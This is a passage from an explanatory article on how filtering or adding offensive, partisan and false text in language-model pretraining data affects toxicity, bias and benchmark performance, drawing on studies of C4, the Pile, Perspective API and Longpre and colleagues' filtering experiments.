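# Effects of training language models on contested or offensive text

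## What counts as contested or offensive text, and how its effects are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, that includes insults, propaganda, partisan argument and false medical advice as well as encyclopedias and textbooks. Many developers remove some of the unwelcome material because they assume a model repeats what it was trained on. Researchers have tested that assumption by training models with and without particular kinds of text, and their results depend heavily on the kind of text and on what they measured.

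### From web text to assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this sum small:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The training loss is a sum that is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that followed. It does not depend on whether the text is true or polite, so if web writers usually finish a certain sentence with a superstition or a slur, training pushes the model to do the same. This training produces a base model, which continues documents competently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

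Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a new and usually much smaller body of text. A company might use it to adapt a general model to legal documents. Post-training turns a model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers, and in preference training, it learns to favour answers that human or automated judges rate higher. Developers also use post-training to discourage insults and false statements. Habits the base model learned in pretraining may therefore not persist in the product people use, and experiments on base models alone cannot show whether they do.

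### Offensive, one-sided and disputed text

Offensive text is insulting, hateful, obscene or threatening. A forum post that calls a politician an obscene name is offensive even if it correctly reports that politician's conviction for fraud. One-sided text argues for or reflects one party's view. If a state news agency covers a border clash by quoting only its own ministers, its report is one-sided but can still be accurate and polite. Disputed text makes factual claims that are false or contested, often in civil language. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it replied politely that coughing can help, which is dangerous to believe.

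Text can be offensive without containing offensive words. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a remark that members of a minority were "bred to be good at sports and entertainment" and little else. It contains no slurs or swearing, and automated detectors classified it as neutral.

Text from the web mixes these kinds of material. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined the corpus on which OpenAI trained its earlier model GPT-2, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Each contains about eight million documents, taken from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. A classifier rated 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText as toxic and 4.3% of those in OpenAI's corpus, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities. Of the documents that appeared in both corpora and came from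 news sites with a known reliability rating, at least 12% (272,000 documents) came from sites of low or mixed reliability. OpenAI's corpus also included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit quarantined. One article in that corpus is both partisan and offensive, because it repeats crude insults against Melania Trump, apparently to accuse the left of tolerating them.

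Less reliable news sites tended to have a larger share of toxic documents, but the association was moderate, with a rank correlation of −0.35 between reliability and toxicity. A filter that removes toxic documents therefore removes a somewhat larger share of documents from unreliable sites than from reliable ones, but it probably leaves most politely worded falsehoods in the data.

### Imitation, recognition and general ability

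A language model trained on a lot of abusive text may write more abuse itself. It may also become better at recognising abuse, which matters for moderating forums. Its general ability, for example at answering exam questions, may rise or fall. These effects can move in opposite directions, although arguments about "bad data" often treat them as one.

To predict the next word in an abusive thread, a model has to learn which words are insults, whom they target and how people answer them. Filtering out such threads therefore reduces both the model's tendency to produce insults and its ability to identify them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that the most heavily filtered pretraining corpora produced the models with the least toxic output and the worst toxicity identification. The effect of filtering on general ability depends on what else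 the deleted documents contained. In the Pile, a large public training corpus, books were unusually profane and sexual, but an automated quality classifier also rated them as unusually well written.

False beliefs can show a similar divergence. In 2021 Lin and colleagues found that larger models generally gave less truthful answers than smaller ones to questions about popular misconceptions. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, the larger models did better. The larger models had probably learned the web more thoroughly, including its errors. The pattern has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), from the team behind the benchmark, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that even base models seem to improve with size.

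### Toxicity scores

Research on offensive text relies heavily on Perspective API, a classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, counted 241 papers that use or study it. The classifier scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of a conversation. Many studies call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5, though Longpre and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.95 for their filters.

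Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, with no help for users moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped handling new requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to use these for comparisons with old results, but not to score new text.

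Gehman and colleagues read a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any ordinary corpus. Suppose the scores are exactly right for that collection, and a researcher applies them to a corpus where one document in fifty is toxic. When toxic and harmless texts are equally common, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In the new corpus the starting odds are 1 to 49, so the same score implies odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. The score also does not measure severity, since a mild insult that the classifier recognises with confidence can score higher than a veiled threat.

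Perspective's scores match human judgments fairly well, but less closely on machine-written text, which is what experiments most often use it to score. Three members of Gehman's team judged 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. Their judgments matched Perspective's 88% of the time on the web documents and 80% of the time on the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation with its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

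Hartmann and colleagues collect other known errors. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long web page is judged only on its opening. It does not account for who is speaking to whom, and it overrates the toxicity of sentences that merely name a minority identity. It gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also measures political hostility poorly. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score against human judgements of incivility was 0.33, where 1 is perfect. A low toxicity score for partisan text is therefore weak evidence about its politics.

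### RealToxicityPrompts and the moving yardstick

RealToxicityPrompts is a standard set of sentence openings for a model to continue. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. A model receives the first half, about twelve tokens on average, and typically writes 25 continuations, which Perspective then scores.

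Researchers summarise the results in several ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that count as toxic. Lower is better for all three, and none has a chance level. The choice of measure greatly affects how toxic a model appears. If every continuation had an independent 2.7% chance of being toxic, the toxic fraction would be about 3%, but the toxicity probability would be about 50%, since $1-(1-0.027)^{25}\approx 0.5$.

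Old and new Perspective scores are hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic ones, down from 21,744 in the 2020 release. When they rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Toxicity scores are comparable when one team scores the models at the same time, but usually not when they come from papers written years apart.

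### Tests of recognition, knowledge and truthfulness

ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognize hate speech that a search for offensive words would miss. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half hateful and half benign, and 98.2% contain no slur or profanity. A model that guesses at random scores about 50%. Each label reflects the kind of examples GPT-3 was given to produce the statement, so the labels are imperfect, although human annotators judged 94.5% of the statements labeled hateful in a difficult subset to be hate speech. Researchers can also have a model continue the statements, which measures whether it imitates them rather than whether it recognizes hate speech.

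The usual test of general ability is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports a score of 34.5% for online workers without special training and estimates about 89.8% for experts. A small research model that already scores near 25%, as every version of GPT-3 up to 13 billion parameters did, can hardly score lower, so an unchanged score does not show that new training text did no harm. The test has some 14,000 questions, so for a model that answers half of them correctly, sampling error alone is nearly one percentage point either way.

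TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also report how many answers were informative. The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Their human participant was truthful on 94% and both on 87%. Because there are so few questions, differences of two or three points between models mean little.

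Free-form answers have no chance level, and many researchers use multiple choice instead. The original format had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, so guessing was right about one time in five. Some wrong options were paraphrases of each other, which let a model do well by picking the odd one out. The original team's 2025 revision offers two options, so guessing scores 50%. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that still reaches 68.9% on this version without seeing the questions, mostly because 25% of the true answers open with a negation and only 6% of the false ones do. Training on text full of flat denials could therefore, in principle, raise a model's score without making it better informed.

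### Four experimental designs

The most direct way to measure the effects of such text is to train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus the documents that a filter flags. But the second model is also trained on less text. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues applied left 61% of C4, a popular corpus of web pages, and they concede that the loss of data may explain the lower question-answering scores. Training a third model on a corpus cut at random to the same size would help separate the effect of removing flagged documents from the effect of having less data. It would not control for other traits that flagged documents share, such as length. In C4, flagged documents were about 2.5 times as long as the average document.

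Other researchers keep a clean corpus fixed and add increasing amounts of offensive text. The model trained on the most offensive text is then also trained on the most text overall, and it may improve for that reason alone. Keeping the total constant creates a different problem, because each offensive document replaces a clean one. A better comparison is with a model trained on the same clean corpus plus an equal amount of extra ordinary text.

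Continued pretraining takes far less compute than training from scratch, so it is common in academic work. But further training on almost anything changes a model, and can erode earlier skills or undo some of its post-training, so these studies need a control corpus. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic and non-toxic documents separately. Its toxicity probability on harmless prompts rose from 0.48 to 0.77 after training on the toxic documents and fell to 0.23 after training on the non-toxic ones. Further training alone cannot explain changes in both directions. Still, text seen at the end of training may have a stronger effect than the same text spread throughout pretraining, so the size of the effect does not transfer directly to full pretraining.

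Correlational studies relate the behavior of existing models to what outsiders know about their training text, without training new models. This is often the only option for commercial systems. Gehman and colleagues noticed that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, produced highly toxic text in fewer attempts than GPT-2, and suggested that the books in GPT-1's training corpus were responsible. That may be right, but the two corpora also differ in size, genre and style, any of which could confound the comparison.

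### One classifier as filter and judge

Another problem is that a filter looks more effective than it is when researchers use the same tool to filter the training text and evaluate the model. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate models. Suppose researchers delete every document that scores above 0.5, train a model on the rest, and score the model's output with Perspective. Politely worded contempt scores low, so it stays in the corpus, and when the model learns to produce it, the output scores low too. Harmless text that Perspective wrongly scores as abusive is deleted, so the model produces less of it and measured toxicity falls.

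Hartvigsen and colleagues demonstrated the first kind of error by having GPT-3 continue from hateful examples while a classifier steered the wording towards a low score. This produced hateful sentences that the classifier missed. Human judges avoid the circularity, and so can a classifier trained on data from a different source. A separate tool may not be independent, however. Detoxify, for example, is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, but it was trained on datasets released by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

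## Leaving documents out: the C4 word list and the Pile's exclusions

A crude way to keep offensive text out of a training corpus is to delete every page that contains a word from a list of bad words. Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google did this when they built C4, the corpus of web pages they used to train their model T5 in 2020. The research collective EleutherAI instead left several whole sources out of its corpus, the Pile.

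### One listed word deletes the page

Raffel's team built C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published a copy of the corpus and examined its filters in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Some filters only tidy the text, dropping lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, pages of fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector is less than 99% sure are English. Another deletes any page with a word from a public file called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first made to stop a search engine from completing users' queries with such words. The list contains slurs, but also "sex" and "porn", and the filter ignores context, so a single use of "sex" in a long guide to infant care would delete the whole guide.

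The word list reduced C4 from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. It removed less than 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained. This is partly because a longer page of ordinary prose has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, a page of $n$ words would survive with probability $0.9999^n$, which is 96% for a page of 400 words and 61% for one of 5,000.

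The list also affected how T5 splits words. The developers built the model's vocabulary from the cleaned corpus, where "sex" never occurs, so T5 has no token for the word and splits it into "s" and "ex".

### What the list caught

Dodge and colleagues drew 100,000 of the deleted pages at random and used an algorithm to sort them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest were hate speech, but others concerned medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care. The clusters show the pages' topics but don't measure offensiveness, so the other 69% of deletions were not necessarily mistakes.

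The team also looked for 22 patterns of words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. For each they computed the pointwise mutual information between the term and deletion:

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{p(\text{term and deletion})}{p(\text{term})\,p(\text{deletion})}$$

The value is above zero when pages with the term are deleted more often than pages in general. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above words for race and ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the deleted pages they read therefore fit the list's purpose, though with a sample this small the percentages could be off by more than ten percentage points either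 way.

The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled, using a statistical model trained on US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The list deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the remaining pages. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages are in White-aligned English and 0.07% are in African American English.

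If African American English made up 0.07% of the corpus after the list removed 42% of its documents, its share beforehand was only about 0.11%. The dialect was either very rare in the crawl or had already been removed by other filters, so the list is not the main reason its final share is so low. The dialect labels are also uncertain, since a model trained on tweets may mislabel informal or sexually explicit writing of any origin as a minority dialect. That would inflate the deletion rate, though probably not enough to explain a sevenfold gap.

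The list did not filter out prejudice expressed without the listed words. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" are positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model built on T5 showed a similar slant. When asked which of two people was, say, the bad driver, it gave answers favourable to Jewish people far more often than to Arabs. Dodge and colleagues do not claim that the corpus caused this, but they recommend that developers stop using word lists to filter web text.

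### Why the Pile has no Congressional Record

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of 22 sources, including web pages, research papers, computer code, court opinions and books. Their general policy was to "document rather than eliminate" worrying material, because whether material is unsuitable depends on what a model is for. They ran a profanity classifier over every source and published the results so that users could decide for themselves. They still left some sources out, which they list in an appendix.

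The best-known exclusion from the Pile is the US Congressional Record, the official account of debates in Congress since 1800. The team found a large quantity of extremely racist content in it, including defences of segregation, and judged it inappropriate for a general-purpose corpus. They also excluded Literotica, a site for short erotic fiction, after downloading and processing it. It contained a lot of stereotyping, including racial fetishes, and needed more scrutiny than they had given any other source. It would also have been the only short fiction in the collection, which they expected to bias a model. There was no other short fiction because they had dropped the large fan fiction archives in favour of sources that were easier to obtain.

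Gao and colleagues report no test of any of these exclusions, although they could have run one. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40-gigabyte samples of the Pile and two other web corpora to compare them. Training another model with some of the Congressional Record mixed in would have shown whether including it led to more racist output, and whether it made answers about American history and law more accurate.

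The choice also seems inconsistent. The Pile includes the proceedings of the European Parliament, books published before 1919, and millions of American court opinions, some of which defend segregation. Excluding the whole Congressional Record also removes its speeches against slavery and for the civil rights acts. Another open corpus, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, includes Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament.

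### Filters on old newspapers and books

Developers like old text because its copyright has expired, but it is full of opinions that a modern publisher would reject. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in Common Corpus, a multilingual collection drawn mostly from 18th- and 19th-century books and periodicals. They found that toxicity filters made for the modern web work badly on it. One classifier they tried gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters, and to harmless passages with words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors made the filtering even less reliable. A word list would have done no better, since in one set of historical newspapers "bitch" was common and always referred to a female dog or other animal.

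Mistaken deletions also do more harm here because the supply of digitised old text is small, whereas a developer who throws away half of a web crawl can download another. Arnett and colleagues therefore built their own classifier. They had the language model Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from 0 to 3 for racial, sexual, religious and disability-related prejudice and for violence, then trained a smaller, faster model on a subset of those ratings. In every dataset, at most 3% of passages received the highest rating. In each category except violence, generally fewer than 5% of passages were rated above zero. The team compared Llama's ratings with people's judgements on only about 15 passages.

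Their rule for using the ratings is lenient. They add up the five ratings, and only passages that total 7 or more count as toxic and are rewritten by a language model. A speech that openly promotes hatred of one race but scores zero on everything else totals 3, so it stays in the corpus with a warning. The sort of speech that kept the Congressional Record out of the Pile would therefore mostly stay in. Arnett and colleagues did not train a language model on the treated text, so whether the leniency does any harm remains open.

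### Higher loss on text by and about minorities

The audits of C4 counted the pages that were left out. In 2021, two teams measured how leaving documents out affects a model, using models that are old and very small by current standards.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) further filtered C4, which had already lost pages to the word list. They scored the remaining pages for toxicity with Perspective and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on those scoring no higher than 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus respectively. The filters reduced toxic generation. With harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.44 without filtering to 0.17 with the strictest filter.

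To measure how much filtering worsened prediction, the team compared the models' average loss per token on test documents, where a higher loss means poorer prediction. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic pages and by 0.9 on the most toxic. Because loss is a logarithm, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 16% and 59%, respectively. A toxicity filter is meant to make a model worse at predicting abuse, but Welbl and colleagues found that filtering also made models worse at predicting harmless text about particular groups.

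They compared losses on sentences from Wikipedia. The unfiltered model predicted text about actresses and male actors about equally well (3.414 against 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for text about actresses. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. On tweets, filtering raised the loss more for African American English than for White-aligned English, even though the loss for African American English was already much higher (5.53 against 4.77).

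The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, but they trained no control model on a randomly cut corpus, so some of this may be due to the loss of data. Any cut as large as the strictest filter's could most harm subjects and dialects that were already rare.

Loss can also understate a bias. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that screen a model's output. If such a filter accepts at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what the model writes, it can raise the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens by at most

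$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln \varepsilon$$

If documents are 100 tokens long and a filter accepts one text in ten, the limit is 0.023. A filter could reject almost all text about women and hardly change the average.

Human judges rated the strictly filtered model more favourably than Perspective did. When the team prompted the model with tweets, Perspective found toxic continuations more often after African American English than after White-aligned English (0.22 versus 0.14). People gave both sets similar, very low toxicity ratings. Many of the high scores that remained after filtering were false alarms. Of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.5 on the standard prompts, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

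Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested ways to detoxify GPT-2 after pretraining rather than filtering its pretraining data. They trained it further on non-toxic comments, or steered its predictions away from toxic text as it wrote. They reported perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority. Increasing the strength of another steering method widened the gap between dialects. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the same messages in White-aligned English, and the ratio approached 400 at the strongest setting, though nobody would deploy a model in that state.

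Xu and colleagues trace the problem to toxicity classifiers' training data. Annotators often do not know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Real abuse also often mentions minority groups by name, so a classifier learns to treat those names as a sign of abuse. A developer who filters pretraining text with such a classifier would repeat these errors.

### A 2025 retest of seven filters

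Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, repeated the audit on newer web text but did not train any models. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl and matched names to a database of 10.8 million people with known gender and origin. Then they applied seven filters and counted the mentions lost. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in the West such as African Americans.

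| Filter (% of mentions removed) | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list of hate terms | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
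| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

C4's word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men. Pornography explains part of this gap, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed was pornographic actor. The results give less support to the idea that filters penalise every minority, because the word list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men.

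These results do not contradict the 2021 finding on dialect, because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted people well known enough to have a database entry and did not consider the dialect of a page. Their figures also understate the effect of C4's rule, because they deleted only the sentences that contained a listed word, while Raffel's team deleted whole pages.

The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Perspective flagged 459 sentences and FastText 2,649, and profanity-check matched only 35.8% of FastText's choices. Two developers who both report having "filtered for toxicity" may have removed quite different text.

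### Llama 2 and later practice

By contrast, Meta did not filter offensive content out of the pretraining data for Llama 2 (2023), though it left out sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals. Its researchers wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and they wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups, the harm that Welbl and colleagues had measured. They also argued that a model that has seen offensive text needs fewer examples in later safety training. Meta published no comparison with a filtered version of Llama 2, so the effect of this choice, like that of the Pile's exclusions, was untested.

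Stranisci and Hardmeier write that Meta detected toxic content in Llama 3's corpus but did not remove it, and used the information later in development. Arnett and colleagues list the same corpus among those that exclude blocklisted websites. Both accounts can be true, since a developer can block pornographic sites and still keep abusive pages from other sites.

Many developers disclose much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a filter for harmful pretraining text in those for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. The companies may still have filtered their data. Google described its filtering for Gemma only in general terms, as a mixture of rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content. The survey needs to be read with some care, because it lists the Pile as filtered with profanity-check,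 whereas Gao and colleagues describe using a profanity classifier only to measure the text.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a recent example of how developers present their choices. In its summary, the company describes the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, as diverse, curated and high-quality. It presents safety in terms of how the finished model answers, reporting that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

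Selecting text for quality does not by itself remove offensive text. The two filters at the bottom of the table select for quality by keeping pages that resemble a respected source. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the filter modelled on OpenWebText discarded 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged, so the proportion of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter in the text it kept.

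## Twenty-eight models trained with and without toxic text

In 2023 Longpre and colleagues from Google, MIT, Cornell and OpenAI ran the kind of test that was missing for Llama 2 and the Pile. They trained 28 models from scratch and varied only the pretraining text. They used some models to test the effects of the age of web pages or the removal of whole sources, and others to test filters for toxicity and quality. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, which is about the size of GPT-2 and very small by current standards.

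### How the team varied the text

The researchers began with the Pile and a version of C4 that still contained the pages the word list would have deleted. They removed near-duplicates from both and scored the documents for toxicity with Perspective. For one model they deleted only documents that scored above 0.95, and for others they lowered the cut-off to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each lower cut-off left a smaller, less toxic corpus. They also applied an inverse filter to C4, which deleted the least toxic 8% of the corpus, with scores below 0.06, and so raised the share of toxic text.

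To test question answering, they fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions, a popular set of questions with answers, and then tested it on about thirty question sets covering Wikipedia, web pages, books, medicine, school science and common sense. To test recognition of abuse, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from the same collection it would be tested on. All the models received the same fine-tuning, so consistent differences between them had to come from pretraining.

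They measured toxic output without any fine-tuning, on RealToxicityPrompts and on a second set of prompts that mention people's gender, race or religion.

The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on the whole corpus. For toxic output, lower is better.

| Documents removed from C4 | Corpus kept | Question answering | Toxic output | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
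| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 | +15.6 | +1.4 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −52.1 | −5.2 |

Question answering got worse with each stricter cut-off after the first. The strictest filter lowered scores most on questions about web pages (−4.4%) and Wikipedia (−3.8%), and hardly at all on academic questions (−0.3%). The tests themselves may account for some of the drop. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) found that a standard test of text prediction contained words from common blocklists, so a model trained without those words would inevitably score lower on it. Question sets built from news and web pages could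 have the same problem.

### Less text or different text

Longpre and colleagues concede that the lower scores may reflect the smaller corpus. They list the same training length for every model of this size, 88,064 steps or about 185 billion tokens, so a model with a smaller corpus trained for as long but on less varied text. C4 had 198 billion tokens before the word-list filter was applied, so the unfiltered model trained on most documents about once, while the model with 61% of the corpus trained on each of its documents perhaps one and a half times.

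The experiments with a quality filter make it unlikely that dataset size explains everything. The filter, which Google used for its models GLaM and PaLM, scores how closely a document resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and removes the documents that resemble them least. When it removed 9% of C4, average question-answering performance rose by 2.5%. When it kept only 46%, the average was still 0.7% above that of the full corpus.

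A large cut can therefore improve a model if it removes the right documents. But the quality filter removed a lot of advertising and repetitive text, which may have been worth little, so its success does not show how well a model trained on a random 61% of C4 would perform.

Among filters that kept similar amounts of C4, the effect depended on which documents were removed. Removing the lowest-quality documents until 73% of the corpus remained raised the average by 1.2%, while removing the highest-quality documents until 73% remained lowered it by 3.1%. The toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0%, which is closer to the effect of removing high-quality documents. Which text was removed also mattered more than how much when the researchers removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing code and mathematics, which made up 19% of the corpus, lowered the average by only 0.1%, while removing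 books, which made up 7%, lowered it by 2.7%.

An earlier experiment, by Welbl and colleagues in 2021, had a similar result. The filter that kept 57% of C4's documents raised a model's loss on the least toxic pages only from 2.30 to 2.32, but on the most toxic pages from 2.62 to 3.28. The filtering therefore did little harm to the prediction of ordinary text, though predicting text is a different task from answering questions. Only much heavier filtering made prediction worse in general. A model trained on 22% of the documents predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

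One experiment did include a random cut, and its result favours the explanation that performance falls because there is less training text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a very small model that learns to fill in missing words. Deleting every sentence flagged as toxic or hateful, about 3% of the corpus, slightly lowered the model's performance, and deleting the same number of harmless sentences at random lowered it just as much. Social bias fell clearly only when the toxic sentences were deleted. However, the corpus was tiny, and losing text harms a model trained on so little more than it harms one trained on C4.

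### Why toxic documents scored well on quality

Longpre and colleagues expected toxic documents to be badly written, but in both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. The quality classifier scores a document only on how closely its vocabulary resembles that of an encyclopedia or a book, regardless of word order, factual accuracy or politeness.

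Books, the most profane and sexually explicit source in the Pile, account for much of this. The classifier's examples of good writing included books, so the Pile's books were bound to resemble them. A novel with swearing characters and a sex scene can score high for both toxicity and quality. The highly toxic documents in the Pile were also 3.5 times as long as the average one. C4 comes from a single web crawl, so the team could not compare sources there. Stories and long essays on the web may have the same effect in C4 that books have in the Pile.

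Documents of high and low quality, however, had about the same levels of profanity and toxicity, probably because very toxic documents are too rare to shift the average. The inverse toxicity filter may still have worked partly as a mild quality filter, since the bland pages it deleted tended to score low on quality. That would explain why removing them improved question answering, even if the toxic text itself did not help.

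Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2% and toxicity identification by 1.3%. Removing OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, reduced them by 5.2% and 1.5%. Removing the Pile's general web crawl, which made up more than a quarter of the corpus, reduced them by 2.1% and 1.9%, and question answering performance fell by 4.8%, its largest drop. These reductions in toxic output are small relative to the performance lost. The strictest toxicity filter reduced toxic output on the Pile by 31.1%.

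The effect of books on toxic output is also close to the noise. For harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 45.4% for models trained on the full Pile and 43.5% for those trained without books. The team's separate results on toxicity filters give 44.4% for the full Pile, a difference of 1 percentage point from the first figure.

A filter can delete individual sentences instead of a whole book or web page. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens, used classifiers to find and remove hateful and sexual sentences. It tested this filtering by training models of 1.2 billion parameters, slightly smaller than Longpre's, and evaluating them without fine-tuning. Filtering improved the results, and a strict filter that removed about a third of the text generally did better than a lenient one that removed 5.5% to 7.3%.

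This is the opposite of Longpre's result, and two differences in design could explain it. Each Dolma model trained on at most 150 billion tokens, while the project's web text contains 2.28 trillion, so even the strict filter probably caused no shortage. Dolma's filters also deleted individual obscene sentences, which kept the rest of a long, informative page in the corpus. The 2.7% loss in Longpre's experiment therefore probably came less from removing abusive text than from removing the useful text around it. Although the strict filter gave better results, the Dolma team used the lenient one for the released corpus, because the strict one would have left them short of their target size.

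### Producing abuse and recognising it

Filtering had a much larger effect on toxic output. With the strictest filter on C4, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 41.8% to 19.8% for harmless prompts and from 84.6% to 55.0% for toxic ones. The inverse filter raised the chance for harmless prompts from 41.8% to 49.6%. On the Pile, the strictest filter reduced it from 44.4% to 31.4%.

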